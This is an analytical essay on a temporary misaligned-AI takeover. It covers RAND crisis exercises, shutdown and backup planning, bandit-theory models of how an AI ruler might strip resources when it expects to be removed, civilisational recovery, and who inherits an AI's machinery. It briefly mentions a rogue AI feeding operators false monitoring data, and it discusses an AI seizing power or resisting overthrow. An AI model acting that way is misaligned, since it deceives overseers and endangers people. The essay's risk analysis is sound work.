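Smith and colleagues list measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But the players did not know which systems were most at risk or how to shut them down selectively. In two sessions, they discussed how the public might react. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that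 people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

After learning that the attacker was an AI, players in every session wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought the AI had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

Four two-hour exercises cannot show how a real crisis would end, and the organisers did not estimate how many people each response would kill. The exercise also gave the players a definite answer about the attacker after a week, which real officials might not get. Colgan and colleagues point out that a rogue AI could give its operators false monitoring data so that nobody realised anything was wrong.

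### How much preparation could help

Much of this damage might be avoidable. Hospitals could have backup power, countries could store food and medicine, and engineers could plan which systems to turn off and in what order. Players in all four RAND sessions wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, including finance, food and healthcare. Gruetzemacher argues that such preparation would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one, and that this might deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

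Preparation would plausibly save lives, but there is little direct evidence of how many. Food is the best-studied part of the problem. Researchers have worked on how to feed people after global disasters, and Gruetzemacher cites a model of how a worldwide loss of infrastructure, for example from cyberattacks, would affect food supplies. The model is better evidence that those supplies are fragile than that any particular stockpile would be enough. Gruetzemacher adds that no country has acted on the research. The RAND exercise did not test how much preparation would help, but Smith and colleagues say that a future version might give the players better-protected infrastructure.

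People have more experience with automatic shutdowns. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect when their frequency becomes abnormal, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Gruetzemacher thinks similar circuit-breakers could work well for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene. They are less suitable for stopping a hostile AI, which would adapt to them. Using them to trigger a nationwide blackout would usually be too risky, because a false alarm could kill many people.

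Some preparations could also help the AI. Backup generators like those that keep a hospital open during a blackout could keep a data centre running after officials have cut its power. To limit the harm from a shutdown, governments would have to protect essential services while making sure that people could still turn off large computing sites. Gruetzemacher proposes that power systems should have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a computer network, and that restarting them should require more than one person.

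Growing dependence on AI could make even a limited shutdown more harmful. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the security executive Gary Barlet warns that work that relies on a widely used model could stop overnight if the model became unavailable. Smaller companies may be especially vulnerable because they often depend on the same few models. The article also describes several bills in the US Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would force developers to restrict or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and include too little about how to do it.

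Preparation could also lead governments to use extreme measures more often. Suppose a worldwide power shutdown would kill 200 million people, while an AI that won would kill 4 billion. To minimise expected deaths, officials should order the shutdown if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing an AI victory. At a 10% chance, the shutdown would save 400 million lives on average and kill 200 million people, but nine times out of ten it would kill them without preventing an AI victory. If food stocks and backup power reduced the toll to 20 million, a chance of just over 0.5% would be enough to justify the shutdown. Each shutdown would then be far less deadly, but officials would have reason to order more of them, including some in response to false alarms.

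## How an AI that expects to lose power would rule

Food stocks, backup power and physical shutdown controls would make it easier for people to overthrow an AI that had taken control. An AI that knew about these measures would have more reason to expect to lose power soon, which could change how it treated people in the meantime. Economists who have studied the same problem in human dictators usually conclude that a ruler who expects to fall soon does more damage in each year he rules.

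### Roving and stationary bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson describes a puzzle from 1920s China. Warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to bandits who raided a place and moved on.

Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to lose whatever they make produce very little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit controls a territory and keeps other thieves out, so he collects more in the long run by taking only a regular share as tax. His subjects keep the rest, which gives them a reason to work and invest. He also gains by preventing murder and paying for public goods that make his subjects more productive.

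McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call this stake in the subjects' output "encompassing". A ruler who takes a third of all income also gets a third of any increase, so he gains from spending a dollar on public goods if it raises national income by more than three dollars. He still raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

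All of this depends on the ruler expecting to stay. Suppose a farm's animals and machines are worth $100,000 and bring in $8,000 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last twenty years will collect $160,000 by leaving them with the farmer. A ruler who expects to last five years will collect only $40,000, so he does better to seize them now. A ruler with no reason to care about future output behaves like a roving bandit. Olson notes that subjects therefore have good reason to want their king to live long.

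An AI could strip the world of resources in a similar way. It could use up fuel reserves, divert electricity from farms and water systems to its own computers, and run power stations until they broke down. Many people could die of the resulting shortages even if the AI was not trying to kill them.

### Four cases with a superintelligent AI

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI far more capable than the best humans. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson removes humanity's protections one at a time.

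At first, governments can still punish the AI, for example with fines or limits on its electricity and computing power. The AI would gain most from theft that went unpunished, less from trade, and least from theft that humans punished. It therefore trades if it believes humans would punish theft, but they will only do so if punishment harms them less than putting up with the theft. For example, they would not shut down the power grid over a theft that did less harm than the shutdown.

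Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. If they would leave for good after any full-scale theft, a patient AI gains more by taking a smaller amount each year.

In a contested takeover, rivalry could also make an AI more destructive. Olson observes that when war makes borders uncertain, a ruler plans less far ahead for any particular territory, even if he expects to keep some territory. An AI that expected to lose a region next year would have little reason to leave anything of value there.

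In the third case, one AI controls everything and people have nowhere else to go. The AI has an encompassing interest in what they produce, so it taxes them if it is patient enough. Thompson expects it to be very patient, because a digital system can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. Its rule could still amount to slavery, but Thompson claims that even a slave-owning AI would provide food, healthcare and education where these increased output, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. The AI might also accept limits on its power to tax if this persuaded people to produce more.

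The last case is closest to an AI that expects to lose power, because the AI has only one chance to take anything. People know they will lose any surplus, so they produce just enough to live on. The AI can steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. Let *E* be the AI's gain from trade, *I* its gain from ignoring people, and β the value it places on a later gain relative to an immediate one. The AI pays in advance if β is at least *I*/*E*. A less patient AI ignores people, and they stay poor. For example, if trade is worth 40 and ignoring people is worth 30, the AI pays in advance only if β is at least 0.75.

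This is not reassuring, because an AI that took over could steal power stations, factories and grain stores that people had already built and could not withhold. It might also force people to work, a possibility this part of the model leaves out. And if it expected to lose power before delivery, it would have less reason to pay in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But an AI that expects to be overthrown would act short-sightedly even if it isn't short-sighted by nature.

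### When taxing pays better than stripping

Thompson's third case gives an exact condition for when the AI will tax people instead of stripping them of everything it can take. It uses four quantities, measured here in yearly periods:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the first year if it strips.
- *s* is what it gets in each later year after stripping, when people produce less.
- *T* is what it gets each year if it taxes. (It does not stand for tenure here.)
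- δ is the AI's discount factor, the value it places on next year's gains relative to this year's.

Taxing for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Stripping is worth *S* in the first year and δ*s*/(1 − δ) for all the years after that. Taxing is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

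The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing people instead of stripping them. The left-hand side is the discounted drop in its yearly income after it has stripped them.

Suppose stripping yields 100 at once and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 40 a year. The AI will tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least 60/90, or about 0.667. If δ is 0.95, taxing is worth 800 to the AI and stripping is worth 290.

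Thompson's AI never faces a risk of overthrow. That risk is not part of his model, but it is simple to add. Suppose the AI keeps the first year's takings for certain, then has a chance *q* of losing power before each following year, and gets nothing once it has fallen. It now has to discount next year's income both for delay and for the chance that it will no longer be in power to collect it. This replaces δ with δ(1 − *q*), and the condition becomes

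δ(1 − *q*)(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With the same numbers, the results are as follows.

| Yearly removal risk *q* | Mean tenure | δ(1 − *q*) | Value of taxing | Value of stripping | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 0.95 | 800 | 290 | Tax |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0.76 | 166.7 | 131.7 | Tax |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 0.665 | 119.4 | 119.9 | Strip |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.475 | 76.2 | 109.0 | Strip |

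The AI switches to stripping when its yearly risk of losing power reaches about 30%. More patience would hardly raise this threshold, since even an AI that valued every future year as much as the present one would strip once the risk exceeded a third. A digital system may be able to last for centuries, but this gives it no reason to preserve a world it expects to lose in two years.

The numbers are invented, and the switching point depends heavily on them. If taxing yielded only 20 a year, the AI would switch to stripping at a removal risk of about 6%. If it yielded 60, the AI would keep taxing until the risk reached 53%. Nobody knows which yield is more realistic, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not how short a tenure would be dangerous.

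The calculation also treats the risk of removal as fixed, although the AI's conduct could change it. Stripping might provoke a revolt or leave people too weak to attempt one. If stripping cut an AI's risk of removal from 20% to 5%, it would be worth 193, while taxing would still be worth only 167. The AI would then strip people it would otherwise have taxed.

People could try to shift the AI's incentives the other way by promising it something if it ruled mildly and then lost power, such as storing it instead of deleting it. At a removal risk of 50%, a promise worth about 37 to the AI, less than one year's tax, would make taxing the better choice. But the AI would have to trust people to keep their word after they had won, and the same problem makes it hard for an AI and humans to bargain their way out of a war.

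Some researchers propose training AI systems to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson uses the original condition to warn AI developers that if such a system took control anyway, it would be more likely to seize everything it could at once than to tax people over time.

### Evidence from human rulers

The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo offers an unusually direct test of Olson's theory. By 2009, a rebel group called the FDLR controlled most of the villages in one chiefdom there. Its founders were former Rwandan soldiers and militia members who had taken part in the 1994 genocide, and the group was notorious for its brutality elsewhere. But it taxed these villages, ran courts in them and almost never attacked them. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a single tax earned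 the group about six times as much per village as pillaging.

In March 2009, 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers began to drive the rebels out. The rebels regrouped in a nearby forest. They could no longer collect taxes, and their pillaging of the villages they had once ruled rose by 350%. A former member of an armed group told the researchers that when fighters know they are about to lose a village, "we make sure to steal as much as possible". Henn and colleagues also describe a model in which the more likely a bandit is to lose control of a village in any period, the more he takes today.

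*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, found that the raids continued for four to five years. In an affected village, the yearly chance of a kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points and the chance of rape by 18. The raiders avoided villages where the army was present and used informants to find valuables, so their motive was more likely theft than revenge or reconquest.

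These rebels had already lost the villages but could still reach them. The closest parallel is an AI that people had removed from general control without destroying every copy. A 2004 peace treaty with other rebel groups did not lead to a similar rise in violence, but Henn and colleagues link it to mutinies and new armed groups in later years. A deal with a defeated AI might likewise protect people at first but encourage other AI systems to attempt takeovers.

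Evidence about national governments is more mixed. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), which Olson co-wrote, tested whether autocrats who expect to rule longer respect property more. Nobody can observe how long a ruler expects to last, so the study used the time he had already served. This is a reasonable substitute because coups become rarer the longer a ruler stays in power. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of an attempted or successful coup was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth.

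They compared time in power with six measures of how secure property and contracts were, including credit ratings, inflation and the share of money kept in banks rather than cash. Autocrats who lasted longer did better on all six, but only three of the results were statistically significant. When they looked at changes within each country over time, five of the six results were highly significant.

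Showing that long horizons caused the better treatment is harder, because a ruler who respects property might last longer as a result of the stronger economy. To check for this, Clague and colleagues predicted each autocrat's tenure from his age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted. Only two of the six results were then significant, and one of those was in the opposite direction from what they expected. They had doubted from the start that these predictors were suitable, and the predictors explained little of the variation in tenure, so the test is weak evidence either way.

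Some of the most secure dictators were also among the most predatory. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001) gives the example of Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic for 31 years and came to control about 85% of its economy. The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua for more than four decades and owned about a third of its economy. Few rulers have had a larger stake in their country's growth, yet income per person in Nicaragua grew by only 0.8% a year, the slowest rate in Latin America.

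Robinson argues that development can help a ruler's opponents. Under President Mobutu, Zaire's road network shrank from 90,000 miles at independence to about 6,000, because he thought good infrastructure would make it easier for people to organise against him. A ruler who cares more about the future can govern worse, because he has more to lose from being overthrown. Natural resources add to the problem by making power more valuable without making public investment more productive. An AI that feared revolt might similarly cut off communications and transport, even if it hoped to rule for a long time.

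Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita also disagree with Olson about long tenures. In their analysis in *Political Life Cycles*, both democratic and autocratic leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in office. Succession may also be risky. *Personalist Property* (2023) examines leadership changes that followed a ruler's terminal illness or accident. It finds that governments became more likely to seize foreign investments during the transition only if the outgoing autocrat had ruled with few constraints from other people. An AI that had governed without human institutions might leave whoever replaced it a similar opportunity to seize property.

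The evidence therefore supports one half of Olson's theory better than the other. Armed groups that suddenly lose their hold on a place do turn to plunder, at least in the Congolese case, but rulers who feel secure do not reliably look after their subjects.

### The Khmer Rouge

Cambodia shows how much harm a short-lived regime can do. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, captured the capital in April 1975 and lost it to a Vietnamese invasion in January 1979. In less than four years, between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people died of execution, starvation, overwork and disease. The same share of the world's population today, around a fifth or more, would be over 1.6 billion people.

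Ideology explains the Khmer Rouge's conduct as a whole better than an expectation of losing power soon, although that conduct resembles what the bandit theory predicts of a ruler with little time left. The leaders did not act as though they expected to fall. They drew up a four-year plan to raise rice yields enormously and pay for industry with the exports. They emptied the cities, abolished money and forced people onto collective farms because they believed this would create a new kind of society. Fear of losing power probably added to the killing as the conflict with Vietnam grew worse, particularly in the 1978 purges near the Vietnamese border.

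Long-lasting rulers have also killed millions of people for reasons that had little to do with revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as a profit-maximiser, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. Olson thought his theory did apply to communist dictators, and pointed out that Stalin's system took a larger share of national output for the ruler's purposes than any earlier regime had. That may explain Soviet military power, but a ruler who maximises what he can extract may still let millions starve. Clague and colleagues could not test the point because most communist countries were missing from their data.

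A misaligned AI might be more like these rulers than like a bandit. If its goals required it to reorganise society in a particular way, it might do so despite great harm to people, however long it expected to rule.

### If robots replace human workers

Thompson's model also assumes that the AI needs what people produce. Otherwise, it has no reason to keep them productive. Sánchez de la Sierra's *On the Origins of the State* found that when demand rose for coltan, a mineral too bulky to hide, armed groups in eastern Congo settled at the mines and protected them in order to tax the output. By contrast, Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own needs to justify guarding him.

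Robots could put all of humanity in the position of those captives. In the earlier example, even an AI that was certain to rule for ever would strip people once the yearly tax fell below 14.5. Robots would presumably also reduce what the AI could get from people after stripping them, but even if that fell to zero, the AI would still strip them unless the tax was worth at least 5 a year. If human labour were worth almost nothing to the AI, it would not be worth preserving, however long the AI expected to rule.

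Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI's computing power might be so valuable for advanced engineering that it would rather leave simple work to people. People could then still do useful work, but that work might be worth less to the AI than the land and energy needed to keep them alive. If a person produced goods worth 5 units a year to the AI, and the land and energy that person needed could run machines that produced 50, the AI would gain by taking the land and energy. Similarly, farmers stopped keeping most of their horses after tractors arrived, even though the horses could still pull ploughs.

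Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human resources. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm people through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to cause less harm, but they would probably have nothing to pay with, since by assumption they own nothing it needs. Their survival would then depend on the AI caring about them at least slightly, or not finding them troublesome enough to remove. If it feared that they might overthrow it, it could have a reason to get rid of them.

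Expecting a long rule could itself lead an AI to stop depending on people. Suppose it would take ten years to build enough robots to replace human workers. An AI that expected to lose power within three years would gain little from starting, while one that expected to rule for a century would have a strong reason to. It might treat human workers tolerably well for the first decade, while it still needed them, but it would then have ninety years in power without depending on them.

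## Whether civilisation would recover

An AI that no longer needed human workers could let most of them die and then lose power. Recovery would depend on the people, farmland, machines and knowledge that were left. If the survivors could rebuild, even over several centuries, the takeover would be a temporary disaster.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) does not count even new dark ages as an existential catastrophe, though they would be terrible. The damage from a short takeover could become permanent if too few people survived, the survivors could not rebuild industry, the land could no longer support them, or the AI killed everyone before it failed.

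### How many survivors would be enough

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez supposes that nearly all of the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems fail for more than six months. She judges how likely it is that the survivors of three catastrophes would die out within about a generation.

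| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. The threshold is low because a group of 100 to 1,000 people may have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the planet. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, for example, descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

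The survivors would still have to feed themselves. Rodriguez describes fit, well-supplied European explorers who died in the Arctic, Australia and Florida because they did not know how to find or prepare the food around them, even though local people lived well there. But she estimates that 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already grow food without much industry. Other people could live on leftover supplies while they learned to grow their own.

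Rodriguez also calculates how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^80, or about 45%. If each group's chance is 90%, the highest she finds believable, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

This calculation assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the others. That is fairly reasonable for droughts, storms and local outbreaks, but much less so if the AI is still active. If there is a 5% chance that a surviving copy regains its strength and kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez's cases include fighting among the survivors, but no outside enemy that is still trying to kill them.

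Even if extinction is unlikely, a second wave of deaths could follow the initial catastrophe. If a pandemic killed half of humanity and civilisation collapsed everywhere, Rodriguez would expect stored supplies to last billions of people no more than about a year. She estimates that hunger and violence would then reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. However, she doubts that the collapse would be worldwide. A reader commenting on her essay is even more doubtful, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could keep only the best farmland and oil wells running. This argument is less reassuring after a takeover, because people might have shut down the power grids to stop the AI.

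Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent from under an hour to about ten hours on each question, so her judgements are informed guesses.

### The case for rebuilding

Societies have recovered from enormous losses before. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century. The video channel A Happier World, summarising a chapter on collapse by the philosopher William MacAskill, puts the toll at about a tenth of the world's population. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but the plague did little to slow the continent's technological or economic development.

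Recovery after the Second World War was much faster. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine-tenths of the city's buildings. Within days, a bank had reopened and some trains and water pumps were running, and within about a decade the population had returned to its pre-war level. West Germany and Japan had passed their pre-war output by the mid-1950s.

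A global collapse would probably leave survivors on several continents, and their conditions would differ. Ord considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely even after a nuclear winter, because New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably escape both direct attack and the worst of the cooling. Michael Aird is less optimistic (*Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*). A takeover could reach places that a nuclear war would spare, since software can spread to any country with an internet connection. Even if the AI left New Zealand alone, the country would have to manage without imported fuel, medicines and computer chips.

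Survivors would have advantages that the first industrial societies lacked. They would know that engines, antibiotics and electric motors are possible, and they could take working examples apart. Libraries in many countries hold printed instructions. Rodriguez mentions prisoners of war who built radio receivers from razor blades, pencils and cigarette packets.

Books can't teach every skill, and people can lose a skill even when examples of the work survive. The Romans left large concrete buildings, yet builders took more than a thousand years to make concrete of similar quality again. How much skill survived a takeover would depend on how long the AI ruled. After three years, most of the engineers, surgeons and machinists who had worked before the takeover could still teach others, if the AI had not killed them, but after sixty years nearly all of them would be dead. If the AI had been running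 industry by itself, it might have trained nobody to replace them and kept its designs in a form that people couldn't read.

### Why this collapse might be different

The historical recoveries had advantages that might be missing after a takeover. The rest of Japan could send food and workers to Hiroshima. The Black Death killed people but left fields, mills and books intact. Recovery could take much longer when a whole political and economic system broke down. The city of Rome did not exceed its ancient peak of about a million people until the 1930s. Even then, civilisations elsewhere had survived and preserved much that western Europe lost. Today's countries depend on the same supply chains, so they could all fail together, leaving no intact society to learn from or trade with.

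Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates how long people would need to rebuild an industrial economy if they had to start again as hunter-gatherers. The estimate has three stages:

- About 2,000 years to establish farming, based mainly on archaeological evidence from the Near East.
- About 2,500 years to develop from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state, based on historical data from 23 regions.
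- About 500 years to industrialise, based on how the share of workers employed in farming fell from 1500 onwards.

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These figures assume favourable conditions, but survivors who kept farming and writing would start much further along.

Even 5,000 years is short compared with how long Earth may stay habitable, and natural disasters would probably not end humanity in that time. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the yearly risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000. That is less than 0.6% over 5,000 years, although a small, scattered population might be more vulnerable than the estimate implies.

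People would probably rediscover farming if the climate allowed, because it began independently in several parts of the world. They are less certain to industrialise again. Industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and scholars still disagree about why. People have since used up much of the coal that was easiest to reach. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise if coal became difficult to get. They could generate electricity from rivers and make charcoal from wood, but charcoal takes a great deal of forest. Metals might be easier to obtain than before, because ruined cities would be full of refined steel and copper. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial society is likely and is unsure about anything beyond that.

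A threat that remained after the collapse could be a greater obstacle to recovery than a lack of coal. Epidemics brought by European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Other populations have regrown after plagues, but in this case the colonists stayed, took much of the land and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states. Survivors of an AI takeover could face a similar threat if the AI kept some territory or machines.

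Hidden copies of the AI on old computers would be less of an obstacle to recovery. People might have to keep their networks disconnected permanently, but earlier generations built cars, antibiotics and nuclear reactors with few or no computers. The danger would grow again once survivors could build powerful computers, because they could then create another AI capable of attempting a takeover.

In a comment on A Happier World's summary, Haydn Belfield, who wrote a 2023 book chapter on the subject, says he thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that neither can be ruled out. He doesn't give a probability for either, and he is more worried that the recovered world might have worse political and ethical systems.

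Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, including one in ten from misaligned AI. These figures rest on his own judgement of each risk, and he offers them only as rough orders of magnitude. Each figure covers the whole sequence from initial cause to permanent loss, so it does not show how likely recovery would be if people overthrew an AI.

### Damage that continues without the AI

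A nuclear winter would be severe but fairly short. Rodriguez finds that extreme cooling from known causes would last one to ten years. After a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures might fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern, where some farming could continue.

Extreme warming could last much longer. Some of the industrial gases the RAND researchers considered stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. If an AI released enough of them and fell from power a month later, the planet would keep warming. An AI could also cause lasting warming through careless industrial growth. *Extinction of the human species* cites a model in which certain low clouds could break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, adding another 8°C of warming. The modellers stress how uncertain this is.

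Some changes would also continue by themselves. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) describes 16 parts of the climate system that can cross a threshold beyond which change sustains itself. Six are likely to cross their thresholds at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, and the results would include the long-term collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets.

Ord and MacAskill both think climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, while Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases. But warming could prevent recovery without killing everyone. A common explanation for why farming began so late is that it required the stable climate that followed the last ice age. If a takeover left the climate too erratic for reliable harvests, small groups might survive indefinitely without ever being able to support a city.

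An AI could also do permanent damage by releasing a synthetic organism, and overthrowing the AI would not undo it. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards one such organism, mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, so they could spread through people, animals and crops.

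### Extinction followed by the AI's own failure

An AI could also kill everyone and then stop working because nobody was left to maintain it. Humanity would be extinct even though the AI's rule was temporary, perhaps lasting only a year or two.

AI systems currently depend on a lot of human work. Rodriguez notes that some places would lose power within 4 to 24 hours if nobody ran the grid, although a robust hydroelectric plant such as the Hoover Dam might in theory keep running for several years. A data centre also needs cooling, repairs and replacement chips, which come from factories in many countries. Without robots to do all this work, an AI with a good power supply might continue for a few years while its hardware gradually failed.

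Vermeer's team at RAND thought that an AI would have to keep running without human support to cause extinction. That is true if it has to track down survivors one community at a time, but may not be if it uses a method that continues on its own. A long-lasting gas or a self-spreading organism could kill the remaining survivors decades after every data centre had shut down.

An AI might do this by mistake, for example by overestimating how well its robots could repair one another. It might also have a goal that did not require it to survive, such as finishing a single task. Or it might release a pathogen to deter an attack, without intending to kill everyone, and find that it could not control the spread.

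A failed takeover that kills everyone is probably much less likely than one that leaves survivors. An AI that could reach every isolated community would probably also be able to maintain its own machines, and one that could not would probably fail before it had killed everyone. The exceptions are methods of killing that need no further work once started. If an AI used one of these, evidence that it could not last long would not be evidence that people would survive.

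### Parfit's comparison

How much worse it would be if people never recovered is partly a moral question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. With today's population, that war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 82 million deaths.

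Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because nearly all of human history may still be to come. He argued that this should matter both to people who want as much happiness as possible and to people who care more about science, art or moral progress, because extinction would prevent almost all the happiness there could ever be and almost everything that people might still achieve.

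Parfit's argument depends on the surviving 1% being able to rebuild. If they couldn't, the war would destroy much of the same future that extinction would. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that this gives people who accept the argument a practical reason to study recovery.

### What a 2% chance of no recovery is worth

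The same reasoning applies to a temporary takeover. Suppose that one kills 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people and carries a 2% chance (an invented figure) that civilisation never recovers. The expected loss is then 820 million deaths plus 2% of humanity's long-term future. Counting a collapse without recovery as the loss of the whole future is a simplification, since some people might live on.

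| Outcome | Deaths now | Expected share of the long-term future lost |
|---|---|---|
| The temporary takeover | 820 million | 2% |
| A war that kills 99%, then certain recovery | 8.1 billion | 0% |
| Human extinction | 8.2 billion | 100% |

Some readers will consider this takeover close to the worst possible outcome, perhaps because they care mainly about people who are already alive. It would kill about eleven times as many people as the Second World War, which killed roughly 75 million. On this view, each victim would lose everything and later generations could not make up for that by living well, so the prospect of civilisation recovering in five hundred years offers very little comfort.

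Others, who give future lives the same weight as present ones, will call the takeover far from the worst outcome. It would leave 98% of the expected future intact, so by their measure extinction would be fifty times worse. But they still have reason to consider the takeover terrible. By Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a 2% loss is equivalent to 200 trillion lives, about 240,000 times the number killed in the takeover. On this view, reducing the chance of no recovery from 2% to 1% would do far more good than preventing all 820 million deaths.

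This way of counting also ranks the takeover as much worse than a war that killed ten times as many people but was certain to be followed by recovery. Many people would find that ranking hard to accept. Critics cited in *Extinction of the human species* add that stakes this large could be used to justify extreme measures, such as pre-emptive military action, and could draw attention away from people suffering now.

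Ord thinks even people who give no weight to the creation of future lives would usually want to prevent a collapse. Aird (2021) partly disagrees in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*. Some people believe we have a duty to avoid creating miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. Apart from the deaths it caused, they might not mind a permanent collapse very much if later generations still had lives worth living.

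The sum also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe applied to every century from now on, humanity could expect only about six more centuries. At Bostrom's rate of roughly a billion lives a century, that is 6 billion future lives, and 2% of them is 120 million, far fewer than the 820 million people killed at the start. The much larger figures hold only if humanity reduces its other risks to almost nothing and keeps them there.

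## What could outlast the AI's rule

Survivors could rebuild their farms, factories and cities and still live under a worse political system than before. An AI takeover could cause such lasting damage in four ways. A human group or another AI could inherit the surveillance, weapons and administration that the first AI had used to rule. Governments could keep the emergency powers they had taken to defeat it. Hidden copies of the AI, or machines it had set running, could continue its work. The takeover could also permanently change people's values or the balance of power between countries.

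### Who inherits the machinery

To control the world, an AI would probably monitor communications, command drones and robots, and manage supplies of food and electricity. People could overthrow it by deleting or disconnecting the model in charge, but most of the cameras, weapons and databases would still work. If the same systems distributed food, the victors couldn't simply turn everything off. They would also need the surveillance to search for surviving copies of the AI. Whoever could give the machines orders would hold much of the AI's power. That might be the commander who led the final attack, an official who had worked for the AI, or a company whose engineers understood the software.

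Victors have reused a defeated regime's facilities before. In 1945, the Soviet secret police began holding their own prisoners at Buchenwald and Sachsenhausen, two former Nazi concentration camps. They kept the camps open until 1950, and thousands of these prisoners died there.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them, so strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work. Once in power, the new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped.

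Normally, plotters would first have to get such systems into the army and government without anyone stopping them. After an AI takeover, robots might already have replaced the army, and there might be no courts, parliaments or independent military units left to resist. A would-be ruler might not need to capture every weapon. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

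Whoever inherited the machines would still have to control them. This might be fairly easy with cameras, databases and simple drones, but much harder with AI systems that had their own goals. People who had just lived through a takeover by a misaligned AI would have good reason to doubt that they could make another AI loyal.

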